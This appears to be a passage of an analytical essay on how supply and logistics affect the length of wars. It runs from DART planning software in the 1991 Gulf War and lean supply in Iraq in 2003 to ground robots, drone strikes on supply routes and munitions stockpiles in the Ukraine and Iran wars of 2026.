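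Even so, the airlift was the smaller part of the effort. American forces used more than two billion gallons of fuel in the theater, which weighed over six million tons, eight times as much as the airlift's entire cargo. They could do this because the region had three of the world's largest refineries and its governments provided more than 2,000 commercial tank trucks. Ships brought most of the heavy equipment to modern Saudi ports that Iraq barely attacked. Once the supplies arrived, soldiers had to open more than half of some 40,000 containers to learn what was inside, and a large share of the stock went home unused.

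Supplies helped keep the Gulf War short by letting the coalition bomb for more than five weeks and then attack with full fuel tanks. But the coalition also had far better aircraft and tanks, fought in open desert, and stopped once it had freed Kuwait. It would very likely have won quickly with half the supplies.

This was also the first large war in which the United States used AI to plan its supply. A deployment plan is a long list of units and cargo, with the date each must arrive. Software called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) let planners edit the list, simulate whether the available ships and aircraft could meet the dates, and try again.

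BBN Systems and Technology led DART's development and described it in a final report, *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997). According to the report, BBN and its partners held their second demonstration on August 3, 1990, the day after the invasion, and installed a first version at the military's transport headquarters in mid-August. They developed it intensively through the autumn and winter, and planners then used it for "portions" of the operation. BBN credits the new workstations with cutting routine analysis of a plan from three days to one.

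Many accounts of AI go much further and say that DART repaid decades of research funding. The claim goes back to a US Commerce Department report of August 1994, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Its summary states that DART "reportedly more than offset" everything the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, had spent on AI in 30 years, but gives no source or calculation. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996), the introduction to a volume of research from the same program, cited the Commerce Department but left out "reportedly" and said DART had paid back all US government investment in AI, not just one agency's.

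A rough check makes the claim that DART repaid 30 years of DARPA's AI research look doubtful. According to the Commerce Department, the Pentagon was spending about $125 million a year on AI research in the early 1990s. If DARPA had spent an average of only a quarter of that over 30 years, the total would be nearly $1 billion. The whole Gulf War airlift cost about $7 billion, at $280,000 a mission, so DART would have had to save about a seventh of that. But BBN says DART helped with parts of the planning, and the airlift had its own scheduling system. Sealift and avoided delays could have added to the savings, but no one has published a total.

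DART probably had almost no effect on the war's length. It saved planners two days per analysis, but it came into use when the build-up was already well under way, and the speed of the build-up depended on the number of ships and aircraft. Its main advantage may have been that planners could compare several options in the time they had needed for one. According to the Commerce Department, another program, AALPS, cut the time needed to plan the loading of cargo aircraft from about a week to an hour, but neither program increased the number of aircraft.

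### Iraq in 2003

After 1991, the American military tried to do without huge stockpiles. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it planned to move faster with less, relying on quick deliveries and better tracking of supplies instead. The war is therefore the closest past test of what supporters of precise supply now want from AI.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq succeeded, with American troops reaching Baghdad, more than 300 miles from Kuwait, in three weeks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sense-and-Respond Logistics*, the general verdict was that troops and supplies had moved faster and more efficiently than in any earlier conflict. But the article also reports a $1.2 billion gap between what was shipped to the Army and what the Army recorded as received. The supply system was leaner, yet huge amounts of surplus equipment piled up in Kuwait. At the same time, crews stripped parts from some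 vehicles to repair others because there were no spares or nobody could find them.

Lean supply worked against an enemy that could do little to exploit its weaknesses. Iraqi fighters attacked convoys on the road to Baghdad, and some American units ran low on food and parts, but the advance paused for days rather than weeks. Twelve years of sanctions and air strikes had weakened the Iraqi army, which probably explains its quick defeat better than American logistics does. A stronger army might have stopped the advance by cutting a supply line, because American units had so little in reserve.

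The occupation then turned into a war of more than eight years. Insurgents made roadside bombs their main weapon, and supply convoys were among their easiest targets. The United States could replace the trucks indefinitely. It left in 2011 because its agreement with the Iraqi government had expired and neither government was willing to accept the political consequences of a new one. Efficient supply had made the invasion quicker, and if it affected the occupation at all, it made staying affordable.

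### What seven cases can prove

The table treats the invasion of Iraq separately from the occupation, and measures the 1944 case from the Normandy landings.

| War or campaign | Change in supply | Side that gained more | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and Prussia, 1866 | Railways | Prussia | 7 weeks |
| France and Germany, 1870–71 | Railways | Germany | 6 months |
| First World War | Railways | Both | 51 months |
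| Northwest Europe, 1944–45 | Trucks | Allies | 11 months |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | Ports and containers | United States | 8 years |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Stockpiles, airlift and planning software | Coalition | 6 weeks |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Smaller stocks, faster delivery | Coalition | 3 weeks to Baghdad |

The cases are only weak evidence that lopsided gains in logistics go with short wars and shared gains with long ones, because only the First World War had a clearly shared gain. If sharing made no difference, that war would have a 29% chance of being one of the two longest of the seven. Counting Iraq as a war of eight years makes the First World War the third longest, and the chance of it being among the three longest is 43%. Adding the American Civil War, in which the Union had the better railways and needed four years to win, would weaken the pattern further.

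The seven wars are also not a fair sample. Historians write about supply in these wars because it made a visible difference, and they write less about wars in which better transport changed nothing. Knowing who won also affects how they judge supply. Prussia's railways look like a model of planning because Prussia won at Königgrätz. If it had lost, historians would probably cite the 18,000 tons stuck behind its armies as a cause of the defeat.

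The effect of logistics is even harder to separate from the overall strength of the two sides. Rich states tend to have both better logistics and more of everything else, so the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 would have been the favorite with any supply system. That coalition also needed five undisturbed months in Saudi ports, and such conditions are unlikely to return. CSIS points out that forces in a war over Taiwan could not assume safe airfields or supply routes over friendly land, and that large stockpiles make attractive targets.

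The Vietnam War alone refutes the claim that ample supply for the richer side guarantees a short war.

Comparisons within a single war are more informative, because the armies and their aims stay much the same. Antwerp opened to Allied ships at the end of November 1944, and supplies soon reached the American depots far more easily than in September. But Germany counterattacked in the Ardennes in December, and the Allies did not begin their main offensive toward the Rhine until February, which suggests that supply alone had not been holding them back. By February their depots were fuller, but the German army had also lost men and tanks in the Ardennes that it could not replace, so the effect of better supply cannot be separated from the effect of German losses.

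## Supplying the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine also allows a comparison within a single war, because both armies changed how they supply their front lines between 2022 and 2026, while the two governments' aims changed much less. In 2022 trucks could drive almost to the trenches. By the autumn of 2026 trucks were unlikely to last long within many kilometers of them, and small machines carried much of the soldiers' food and ammunition.

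### Railways and trucks in 2022

The Russian army moves most of its heavy supplies by train and has relatively few trucks to take them further. This works better for defending Russia, where the army can fall back along its own tracks, than for invading another country. In late February 2022 Russian forces drove toward Kyiv from Belarus, and satellite images soon showed a column about 40 miles long on the roads north of the city. It barely moved for more than a week. Ukrainian troops had blown up bridges, flooded the valley of the Irpin river and ambushed the leading vehicles, while many of the troops behind them ran out of fuel and food. By early April Russia had withdrawn from the whole region.

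Hamilton, writing in Defense One, blames a supply system that did not anticipate shortages. Russian units found out they lacked parts only when vehicles broke down, and they tracked ammunition by hand, which was too slow to keep pace with the fighting. But better forecasts would probably have helped the convoy less than he implies. Russian planners expected Kyiv to fall within days, so software that worked from their plan would have forecast a need for only a few days' fuel. Forecasts also could not have replaced the destroyed bridges.

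As the retreat showed, maintenance and fuel matter most when the front is moving. Oryx, a volunteer group that counts losses from photographs, listed about two in five of the tanks Russia lost in the first months as abandoned or captured. The share fell sharply once the front settled. Better supply could have saved some of those tanks in the spring of 2022, but by 2024 enemy fire caused most losses, and fuel deliveries could do little to prevent them.

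In the south, Russian troops could bring supplies by rail through Crimea, and they advanced further and kept most of the territory they took. Ukrainian defenses there were also weaker, so the railways only partly explain these gains.

Attacks on supply lines decided one campaign that year. Russia had captured the city of Kherson, west of the Dnipro river, and had to supply its troops there over a few bridges. In the summer Ukraine began firing American HIMARS rockets at those bridges, and at ammunition depots up to 80 kilometers behind the front. Ferries could not carry enough to replace the bridges. In November the Russian commander announced that he could no longer supply the city, and pulled his troops back across the river. The retreat did not noticeably shorten the war, because the river now protected the Russian troops.

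### How drones closed the roads

Rockets are expensive and scarce, so the Russian army could limit the damage by moving its depots out of range and driving supplies further. Drones made the drive itself dangerous. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target while watching video from its camera. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) puts the maximum range of these drones at around 35 kilometers behind the forward positions. Both sides fly so many that a truck near the front is easy to find and cheap to destroy.

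*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes the effect on Ukrainian supply. Large trucks still reach distribution points in the rear. From there, soldiers move the load to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally onto their own backs. Each transfer reduces how much can move at once and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can spot. If a soldier carries 25 kilograms, one five-ton truckload takes 200 trips on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk up to 25 kilometers to reach or leave their positions.

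Drones also increase the supplies troops need. Units that scatter and dig in to survive use more building material, batteries and jamming equipment, and they need these delivered to many small positions instead of a few large ones. Wounded soldiers have to be evacuated along the same routes.

### Ground robots

Ukraine has answered with large cargo drones, which deliver almost all the food, ammunition and water to some positions, and with ground robots, low carts on wheels or tracks that an operator usually steers from a shelter. The Defense Ministry counted 7,511 robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, as Farrell reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* puts August at more than 25,000. The great majority are supply runs. Others evacuate the wounded,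 lay or clear mines, or attack.

Only Ukraine can check these figures, and they count only successful missions. Bidochko notes that mines, drones, gunfire, lost radio links and rough ground often destroy robots. Without a count of failures, nobody outside the Ukrainian military can work out how many robots it loses per ton delivered. In the most extreme case she describes, Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch a soldier trapped for 33 days. The seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometer trip.

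A battalion commander estimated that robots handle about 80% of front-line supply in Ukraine's Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Bidochko puts the share at up to 90% in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. These are among the units that have invested most in robots, so the average across all units is probably lower. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later.

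That is only about 10 tons a day, or two truckloads. Ukraine has not published a total for the whole front. As a rough estimate, if every mission in October had been a supply run with a 200-kilogram load, the robots would have delivered about 6,300 tons that month, or some 200 tons a day. The Red Ball Express would have moved that daily total in about 40 truckloads.

The robots matter more as a substitute for labor. A robot run with 200 kilograms replaces eight trips by soldiers carrying 25 kilograms each. If October's missions averaged that load, they replaced about 250,000 trips on foot, the work of about 8,000 soldiers each carrying one load a day. The true saving is smaller, since some missions were not supply runs, each robot needs a crew, and a unit with no robots would use more cargo drones. It is still substantial for an army short of infantry.

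The number of casualties the robots prevented depends on how dangerous the trips would have been for soldiers. If one trip in a thousand would have led to a death or injury, the robots prevented about 250 casualties in October, or 2,500 if the rate was one in a hundred. Without the robots, though, many of those trips would not have happened. Commanders would have sent fewer supplies or given up positions they could not supply, so part of the benefit is ground that Ukraine still holds.

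Robots are slow. In March 2026 one took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from a position about 12 kilometers away near Pokrovsk, averaging about two kilometers an hour over the round trip. A drone hit it on the way and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Robots can keep a defender supplied at that speed, but an attacker who breaks through needs far more ammunition over a growing distance and would soon outrun them.

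### Logging and points

Delta is the Ukrainian military's shared digital map of the battlefield. Units log each successful robot mission in Delta and earn "e-points", which they can spend on equipment in an online store called the Brave1 Marketplace.

Hamilton wanted consumption at the front to drive supply back to the factory. The points system works similarly, without forecasting. A brigade that wears out its robots can order more without waiting for a ministry to notice a shortage and sign a contract, and manufacturers learn which models the troops prefer.

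If every run earned the same number of points, crews would have a reason to choose short, safe ones. Units with many robots earn the most points, while a brigade that has lost most of its robots may need new ones more but earn fewer points. Some of the growth between January and October may come from units that had always made the runs but now had a reason to log them because they earned points. However, the fourfold rise is too large for that to be the main explanation, especially since almost every Ukrainian brigade created a ground-robot company or battalion over 2025 and 2026.

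Ukraine now records tens of thousands of supply missions a month, and these records could provide the wartime data that forecasting models need. They could show which routes and hours are most dangerous, provided units also log the missions that fail.

### What AI contributes

Demand forecasting is the use of AI most similar to the American programs, but there is little evidence for it in Ukraine. Hamilton gives no figures for Ukraine's forecasting, and his detailed examples come from the US Army. Ukraine's worst shell shortage, in early 2024, came while Congress delayed American aid for months. The shortage was widely expected, but anticipating it did not provide more shells.

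Repair has improved mostly because it moved closer to the front. Early in the war Ukraine sent damaged German howitzers to Lithuania, and later it set up workshops with foreign manufacturers on its own territory. American soldiers in Poland talked Ukrainian mechanics through repairs by phone and video. If a howitzer fires for 60 days between failures and each repair takes it away for 60 days, it is available half the time. If a nearby workshop returns it in 20 days, its availability rises to 75%. This gain requires no prediction and is much larger than any reported in American trials of predictive maintenance.

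Drones have also made breakdowns more dangerous. In earlier wars, a crew could often tow a stranded vehicle away at night. Now a vehicle that stops within range of FPV drones is likely to be hit before help arrives, so a worn part can lead to the loss of the whole vehicle. This makes it more useful to have warning of a likely breakdown before a drive. The benefit is limited, however, because armies now keep most of their armored vehicles out of that range and replace robots instead of maintaining them carefully.

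AI is only starting to drive the robots. In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (2026) reports that a Ukrainian regiment's robot followed a route for almost 20 kilometers with nobody steering, after soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D map. The crew was still needed, but it could watch for mines and Russian drones instead of driving. Someone also has to scan the route in advance, and shellfire can change a road overnight.

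*AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports a longer run in which AI drove several robots. The manufacturer, Tencore, calls it the first operation of its kind in the world. The claim is hard to check, since Tencore had earlier said a summer mission was "maybe" the first. But if Tencore could present such a run as a world first in December 2026, humans must have steered nearly all of that year's missions.

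AI could matter more if it let one soldier supervise several robots, since trained operators are scarce, or if it kept a robot moving after jamming cut its radio link. Software also makes supply runs more dangerous for the other side. It helps drone pilots spot vehicles in video, and it can hold a drone on course in the last moments of an attack.

Most of the gain so far comes from cheap machines and how units organize them. Bidochko argues that the robots take over labor without making the army much more lethal. She also reports that officers in the Third Army Corps credit the robots with cutting paperwork. Junior officers decide how to carry out an order, and they coordinate with other units through a shared live picture instead of waiting for approval from above. The Pentagon is beginning to adopt ground robots too, but Croxton (2026) reports in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine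 into wider use of ground robots* that many of the American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. An army that cannot risk losing its robots will hesitate to send them where Ukraine does.

### A satellite link that others control

Many of the unmanned systems on both sides have relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, or on Starshield, its military counterpart. In late 2025 a Russian unit used Starlink-guided drones to attack moving vehicles on the highway from Dnipro to Pokrovsk, the main Ukrainian supply route in the western Donbas. SpaceX responded in early 2026 by cutting off terminals that moved above a set speed, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Russia lost the use of these drones against trucks, while Ukrainian drones kept working because they had access to Starshield.

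Starlink's speed limits began to affect Ukraine on October 14, 2026, during a dispute between Presidents Trump and Zelensky. Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above 160 kilometers an hour, and several operations failed. *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (Landers and Nawaz, 2026), a PBS report, confirms that the network was not working at full capacity that day. By the next day the threshold had fallen to 60–80 kilometers an hour, and a day later it rose again. Western news reports, citing unnamed sources, said the order came from the White House.

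A speed limit affects strike drones much more than supply robots, which travel well below it. A complete shutdown would stop any robot that depends on the link and can't navigate on its own. Analysts have warned that China's automated logistics would fail if an enemy jammed its data links. Ukraine's experience points to the further risk that an ally may cut such links.

### Attacks on Russian supply

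Ukraine uses the same combination of cheap aircraft and satellite links to attack Russian supply far beyond the range of FPV drones. Ukrainians call these attacks, on targets about 35 to 300 kilometers behind the front, "middle strike". The main weapon against trucks is the Hornet, an American-built drone that costs around $5,000, less than most of the trucks it hits. In the spring and summer of 2026, Hornets attacked fuel tankers and supply trucks on roads that long Russian columns had previously used safely.

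Ukrainian drones hit Russian trucks 630 times in August and 770 times in September, the most of any month in the year to that point, according to Axe (2026), in *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare*. The figures appeared in Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, and no neutral count confirms them. Cristóbal Jané (2026), in *Intelligence Assessment*, an analyst who counts only attacks he can verify, found a fall in Ukrainian attacks of every kind over the same two months:

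| Count | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on trucks (Axe) | 630 | 770 |
| All verified drone attacks (Cristóbal Jané) | 973 | 619 |
| Verified attacks in the south only (Cristóbal Jané) | 612 | 271 |

The two counts can't be measuring the same thing, since September's truck strikes outnumber all verified attacks that month. Both may still be right about the direction of change. Most of the decline that Cristóbal Jané found was in Crimea and the neighboring Russian region of Krasnodar, while the areas around Mariupol and Zaporizhzhia, where the main supply highway runs, followed a different pattern. Ukrainian units may have shifted their attacks to the highway. Jané also considers it possible that Russia had hit the warehouses and launch sites the drones came from.

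Even 770 strikes in a month would destroy only a small part of the cargo. If 1,000 trucks used the roads each day, the strikes would hit about 26 of them, or 2.6%. A driver who made ten trips in the month would have a 23% chance of being hit. Russia can replace the cargo, but it has to persuade drivers to keep going, and it now sends trucks in convoys with their own air defenses. Convoys wait until they are full and move at the speed of the slowest vehicle, and their air defenses cannot protect anything else. The delay and the escorts probably hurt Russia more than the loss of the trucks.

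Russia also uses ground robots, and Ukraine targets them. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that these losses force Russia to use soldiers and armored vehicles for supply runs. But a separate tally by Ukraine's General Staff gives 3,213 robots since 2022, fewer robots over a longer period. Both counts are Ukrainian, and at least one must be wrong unless the larger one includes robots that were hit but not destroyed.

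### The Kerch bridge and the fuel shortage

The bridge over the Kerch Strait joins Crimea to Russia by road and rail. On November 16 and 17, 2026, Ukrainian strikes brought down its main road span, and Reuters verified the footage. Kitachayev writes in *From Crimea to Kyiv, Bridges Become Targets in Russia’s War on Ukraine* (2026), a Moscow Times article, that the loss forced Russia to divert military supplies to a highway through occupied southern Ukraine.

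Most military traffic had left the bridge long before it lost its road arch. After an earlier attack in 2022, Russia barred fuel tankers from the bridge and sent heavy trucks by ferry, according to Vigil Consilium's *The Kerch Bridge lost its road arch* (2026). Russia lost the passenger road and a reserve route. The railway beside the road matters more, and accounts of its condition differ. Vigil Consilium reports that trains were crossing again on November 17. The Insider's *Ukraine is targeting the main and backup supply routes to Crimea* (2026) reports that the Russian transport ministry announced on November 19 that train traffic was suspended.

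The remaining road is the highway along the Sea of Azov that the Hornets have been attacking. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, expects supply to Crimea to suffer as a result, according to *Russia lost the Kerch Bridge's road span* (Zoria, 2026). Ukraine had also struck at least six bridges along this route since early October. John Helin, an analyst who founded the Black Bird Group, told The Insider that even brief closures slow trucks by pushing them onto secondary roads. He warned against concluding that Crimea is nearly cut off. Russia repairs small bridges and builds temporary crossings, and he distinguishes between stopping traffic for days or weeks and stopping it for months.

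The fuel shortage in Crimea shows how an attack on one route can crowd another. Fuel tankers did not use the Crimean Bridge, but after its road span fell, ordinary traffic moved to the ferries and left less room for fuel trucks. Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian center that studies the occupied territories, gives this explanation in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Crimea faces fuel crisis after Crimean Bridge strikes* (2026). Residents lined up for fuel and stocked up on food, according to the same outlet's *After the Crimean Bridge strikes* (2026). Vigil Consilium had found no rationing by November 18, so the effect on civilians took some days to appear. *How Ukrainian Strikes Triggered Blackouts, Fuel Bans, and Transport Chaos in Crimea* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Crimea had already had fuel bans in June, when drones destroyed a railway bridge in the north of the peninsula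 and knocked out power. None of these reports establishes that the army in Crimea ran out of fuel, and armies usually get fuel before civilians do.

Ukraine also attacks Russia's fuel production. In August 2025 Reuters calculated that drone strikes had shut down about 17% of Russia's refining capacity, and Ukraine stepped up its strikes on Russian oil and gas sites in 2026. Gasoline ran short in several Russian regions in 2025, and the government restricted exports. But tanks and heavy trucks burn diesel, and Russia makes about twice as much diesel as it uses at home. It could therefore lose a large part of its refining capacity before the army ran short, although it would lose export income much sooner. So far, strikes on bridges and roads have kept fuel from the troops more directly than strikes on refineries.

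Russia also attacks Ukrainian supply. After the Kerch strikes, it fired ballistic missiles at bridges in Kyiv, killing three people and stopping traffic across the Dnipro. Those bridges mostly serve the city, which is at least 300 kilometers from the heaviest fighting, and the analysts Kitachayev consulted described the result mainly as disruption to civilian life.

### Whether the front moved

ISW estimates that Russian forces took about 140 square kilometers in October 2026 and lost about 167, a net loss of 27. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), which ISW analysts helped write, reports that this was the second month in a row in which Russia lost ground. In 2025, Russia gained around 400 square kilometers a month. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reported the same finding in Newsweek.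 The Ukrainian General Staff put Russian losses in October at 54,400 killed or seriously wounded, the highest monthly total of the war. That count comes from Russia's enemy, but ISW also judges that Russia is recruiting fewer soldiers than it loses.

The Russian advance stopped, but the front hardly moved. Russia's net loss of territory in October, spread along the front of about 1,200 kilometers, would make a strip 23 meters wide.

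Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counterattack near the town of Lyman, is the best evidence that better supply can help an attacker. The Third Army Corps, which relies heavily on ground robots, claims to have regained 277 square kilometers. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) puts the gain at about 88 square kilometers. Some of the difference may be ground that neither side firmly held. By Axe's account, the operation reversed 18 months of Russian gains in the area, though it took from March to October. Robots did some of the carrying and fighting, and aircraft and strike drones did much of the rest. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that the operation was a local success, not a decisive change in the war.

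Drones have probably hindered the supply of attacking troops more than robots have helped it. A defender needs modest amounts of food, water and ammunition at fixed positions, and a robot moving at walking pace or slower can deliver them. To exploit a breakthrough, an attacker has to bring tanks, fuel and shells forward in bulk, over ground where drones can see every vehicle. The technology therefore makes it harder for either army to advance. Helin thinks the Ukrainian strikes and Russia's growing shortage of soldiers make it hard to see how Russia could speed up an offensive that has "slowed to a crawl".

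In Bellany's model, a campaign against supply breaks a stalemate only if it cuts supply deeply and for a long time. Nobody outside the Russian military knows how much Russian supply Ukraine has cut because, as Vigil Consilium notes, no capacity figures for the Crimean routes are public. Helin distinguishes between disrupting supply for weeks and for months, and by his account Ukraine has not met Bellany's condition.

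### Whether the war got longer

Ukraine's strikes on Russian supply, along with those on oil and gas, were a central part of its effort to force an end to the fighting in 2026. Moscow responded by intensifying its own attacks. In December 2026 the war was still going on after more than 57 months, longer than the First World War had lasted.

Robots cannot have caused the stalemate, since the front had barely moved for most of the time since late 2022 and Ukraine had few robots before 2025, but they may have prolonged it. Ukraine is the first large war to test Konaev's prediction that robot supply vehicles would lengthen wars. She expected this to happen through public opinion, but in Ukraine the more immediate effect is on the number of soldiers available to hold trenches, because robots free them from carrying supplies. A brigade also has to leave a trench it can no longer supply. If robots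 kept Ukraine from running out of infantry in 2026, they lengthened a war that Russia might otherwise have won, much as better ports lengthened South Vietnam's war.

The timing fits this reading, but it also fits others. Robot missions quadrupled in the same months in which Russia lost its satellite-guided drones, Ukrainian strikes on trucks expanded, and Russian losses overtook recruitment. Any one of these could have stopped the Russian advance. Ukraine is best placed to separate their effects, because Delta records how many supply runs each brigade made and when. Comparing brigades that got robots early with similar ones that got them late would come close to a controlled trial, which American predictive maintenance has never had. The comparison would have to account for unit strength, because strong units such as the 3rd Assault Brigade were among the first to build large robot forces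 and might have held their ground without them.

Russia may soon change the balance by mobilizing hundreds of thousands more troops, which Farrell's report from the drone unit describes as likely. If Ukraine's robots replace the labor of roughly 8,000 soldiers, even a partial mobilization would add many times that number to the Russian side. Russia would also have to feed the new troops along roads that Ukrainian drones already watch.

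## Weapons production and stockpiles in the Ukraine and Iran wars

Robots and trucks can carry only what factories have made and depots have kept. The calculation for the hypothetical army with 1,000 tanks works for any weapon:

months of endurance = stock / (monthly use − monthly production)

The formula applies to one type of weapon at a time, and its result limits how long a war can last only if nothing else can do that weapon's job.

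### How long a stock of Patriots lasts

The Patriot is an American ground-launched interceptor, a missile that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. The United States fired Patriots in large numbers in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) gives CSIS's estimate that American forces held about 2,330 before the war and fired 1,060 to 1,430 in the first 39 days. The midpoint is about 32 a day, or 960 a month. The manufacturer makes 600 a year, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published that April, and about half go to allies. American forces therefore receive some 25 a month:

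2,330 / (960 − 25) = 2.5 months, or about 75 days

| Change | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 75 days |
| The United States keeps all 600 Patriots made each year | 77 days |
| The factory makes 2,000 a year and the United States keeps them all | 88 days |
| Output stays the same, but forces fire 10% fewer | 84 days |

The manufacturer aims to produce 2,000 missiles a year by 2030. Reaching that target would make the stockpile last 13 days longer, even if no missiles went to allies. Firing 10% fewer missiles would add nine days without any new factories. Production has so little effect here because only 25 new missiles are added each month, while 960 are fired.

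In a slow war, production matters more. If American forces fired only 50 Patriots a month, the same stock would last nearly eight years. Firing 10% fewer would add about two years, but keeping all 600 missiles produced each year would replace every one fired, so the stock would last indefinitely.

Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, and CSIS estimates that Iranian launches had fallen by 90% after a week. The rate of use at the start was therefore much higher than the 39-day average.

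### The price of a shot

Cost exchange compares what a side spends to destroy a target with what the target cost the enemy. The amount spent is the weapon's price divided by its chance of success. If a first-person-view drone costs $500 and one in ten destroys a $3 million tank, the attacker spends $5,000 per tank destroyed and the defender loses 600 times as much.

Air defense often costs more than the attack it is meant to stop. The American copy of Iran's Shahed-136 drone costs $35,000, and the original probably costs about the same. An AMRAAM, one of the air-to-air missiles that American and Gulf pilots fired at these drones, costs about $1 million, or 29 times as much. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war. At these prices, the drones would have cost about $70 million, and firing one AMRAAM at each would have cost about $2 billion.

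The United States could afford 2,000 AMRAAMs, since the Pentagon spends more than $2 billion a day. But that many would probably exceed a year's production, so the supply of missiles would limit the defense long before money did. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* made the same point about the wider shortage in July 2026, describing the immediate problem as time rather than money.

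Comparing the prices of an interceptor and its target also leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. A Patriot costs about $4 million, far more than a drone, but the United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD, its other main ground-based interceptor against ballistic missiles. Firing a Patriot to protect one of those radars is well worth the price. CSIS found that American forces rarely used their most expensive interceptors on cheap drones, so the widely assumed use of Patriots against Shaheds explains little of the shortage.

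Attackers face a similar choice. A JASSM, a stealthy long-range cruise missile launched from aircraft, costs $2.6 million and carries a 1,000-pound warhead. A bomb of the same weight with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, but the aircraft has to fly much closer. The United States fired many JASSMs and other long-range missiles in the first days against Iran, then switched to cheap bombs once it had destroyed much of the air defense, so running short of one strike weapon did not stop the bombing. CSIS sees no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard Missiles for shooting down ballistic missiles.

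### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have fought for so long that production matters more than the stocks they started with. Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated in early 2026 that Russia made about seven million artillery shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025, up from 400,000 in 2021. Ukraine's shells come mostly from abroad. The European Union aimed to be able to make two million a year by the end of 2025, and the United States was still far below its target of 100,000 a month. Both armies largely fire the shells that reach them, so a shortage reduces their fire but does not force either to stop by a particular date.

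Drones have partly made up for Ukraine's lack of shells. Ukrainian officials said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million in 2024. Both countries buy many of the motors, batteries and other parts from China, which gives China some control over how long each side can keep fighting.

Russia's armored vehicles come largely from storage. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) estimated that Russia lost about 1,400 tanks in 2024 and built or refurbished more than 1,500, most of them old Soviet tanks from storage. Analysts who count vehicles in satellite images found about 7,300 tanks in Russian storage before the invasion and roughly 3,000 by 2025, many of them in poor condition. Estimates of new production are around 250 tanks a year. With that production,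 3,000 stored tanks would last 2.6 years at the 2024 rate of losses, or nearly seven years if Russia lost only 700 a year.

Russian tank losses fell sharply in 2025, as drones made armored attacks too dangerous and commanders sent infantry on foot or on motorcycles instead. The main weakness in Ćorić and Smiljanić's forecast that Russia was close to collapse is that an army running out of a weapon can use less of it, as Russia did with tanks at the expense of its soldiers' lives.

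Russian recruitment roughly kept pace with casualties in 2024 and 2025. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reported about 450,000 new contract soldiers in 2024 and 420,000 in 2025, both close to the Russian casualties that Euromaidan Press gives for those years. The match is less exact than it looks, because the recruitment and casualty figures come from opposite sides of the war and many of the wounded return to duty. Still, it explains why high casualties did not shrink the Russian army before 2026, when losses overtook recruitment.

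Ukraine has been calling up around 30,000 people a month, but many do not stay. In January 2026 its defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Some soldiers might stay if robots took over the most dangerous supply runs, but better maintenance would not bring back those who have already left.

Ukraine spent 34% of its GDP on its military in 2024, compared with about 7% for Russia, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Ukraine can sustain this only because allies pay for much of its other spending, and in December 2025 the European Union agreed to lend it €90 billion over two years. Russia has paid for the war partly by raising taxes and drawing down a reserve fund. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in the Iran war raised the price of Russia's oil exports, although Ukrainian strikes on refineries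 and ports reduced the benefit.

Foreign stockpiles also run low. Vadym Skibitskyi, a deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said in October 2025 that North Korea had sent Russia 6.5 million shells since 2023, but that deliveries had fallen by more than half that year because North Korea's stockpile was low. Ukraine's scarcest import is the Patriot interceptor. According to CSIS, Ukraine has received about 600 since the invasion, roughly half as many as American forces fired in 39 days against Iran. By July 2026, Ukraine reportedly had few left and wanted 300 more by winter.

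### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets before a ceasefire took effect on April 8. Peace talks that month failed, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports while the truce continued.

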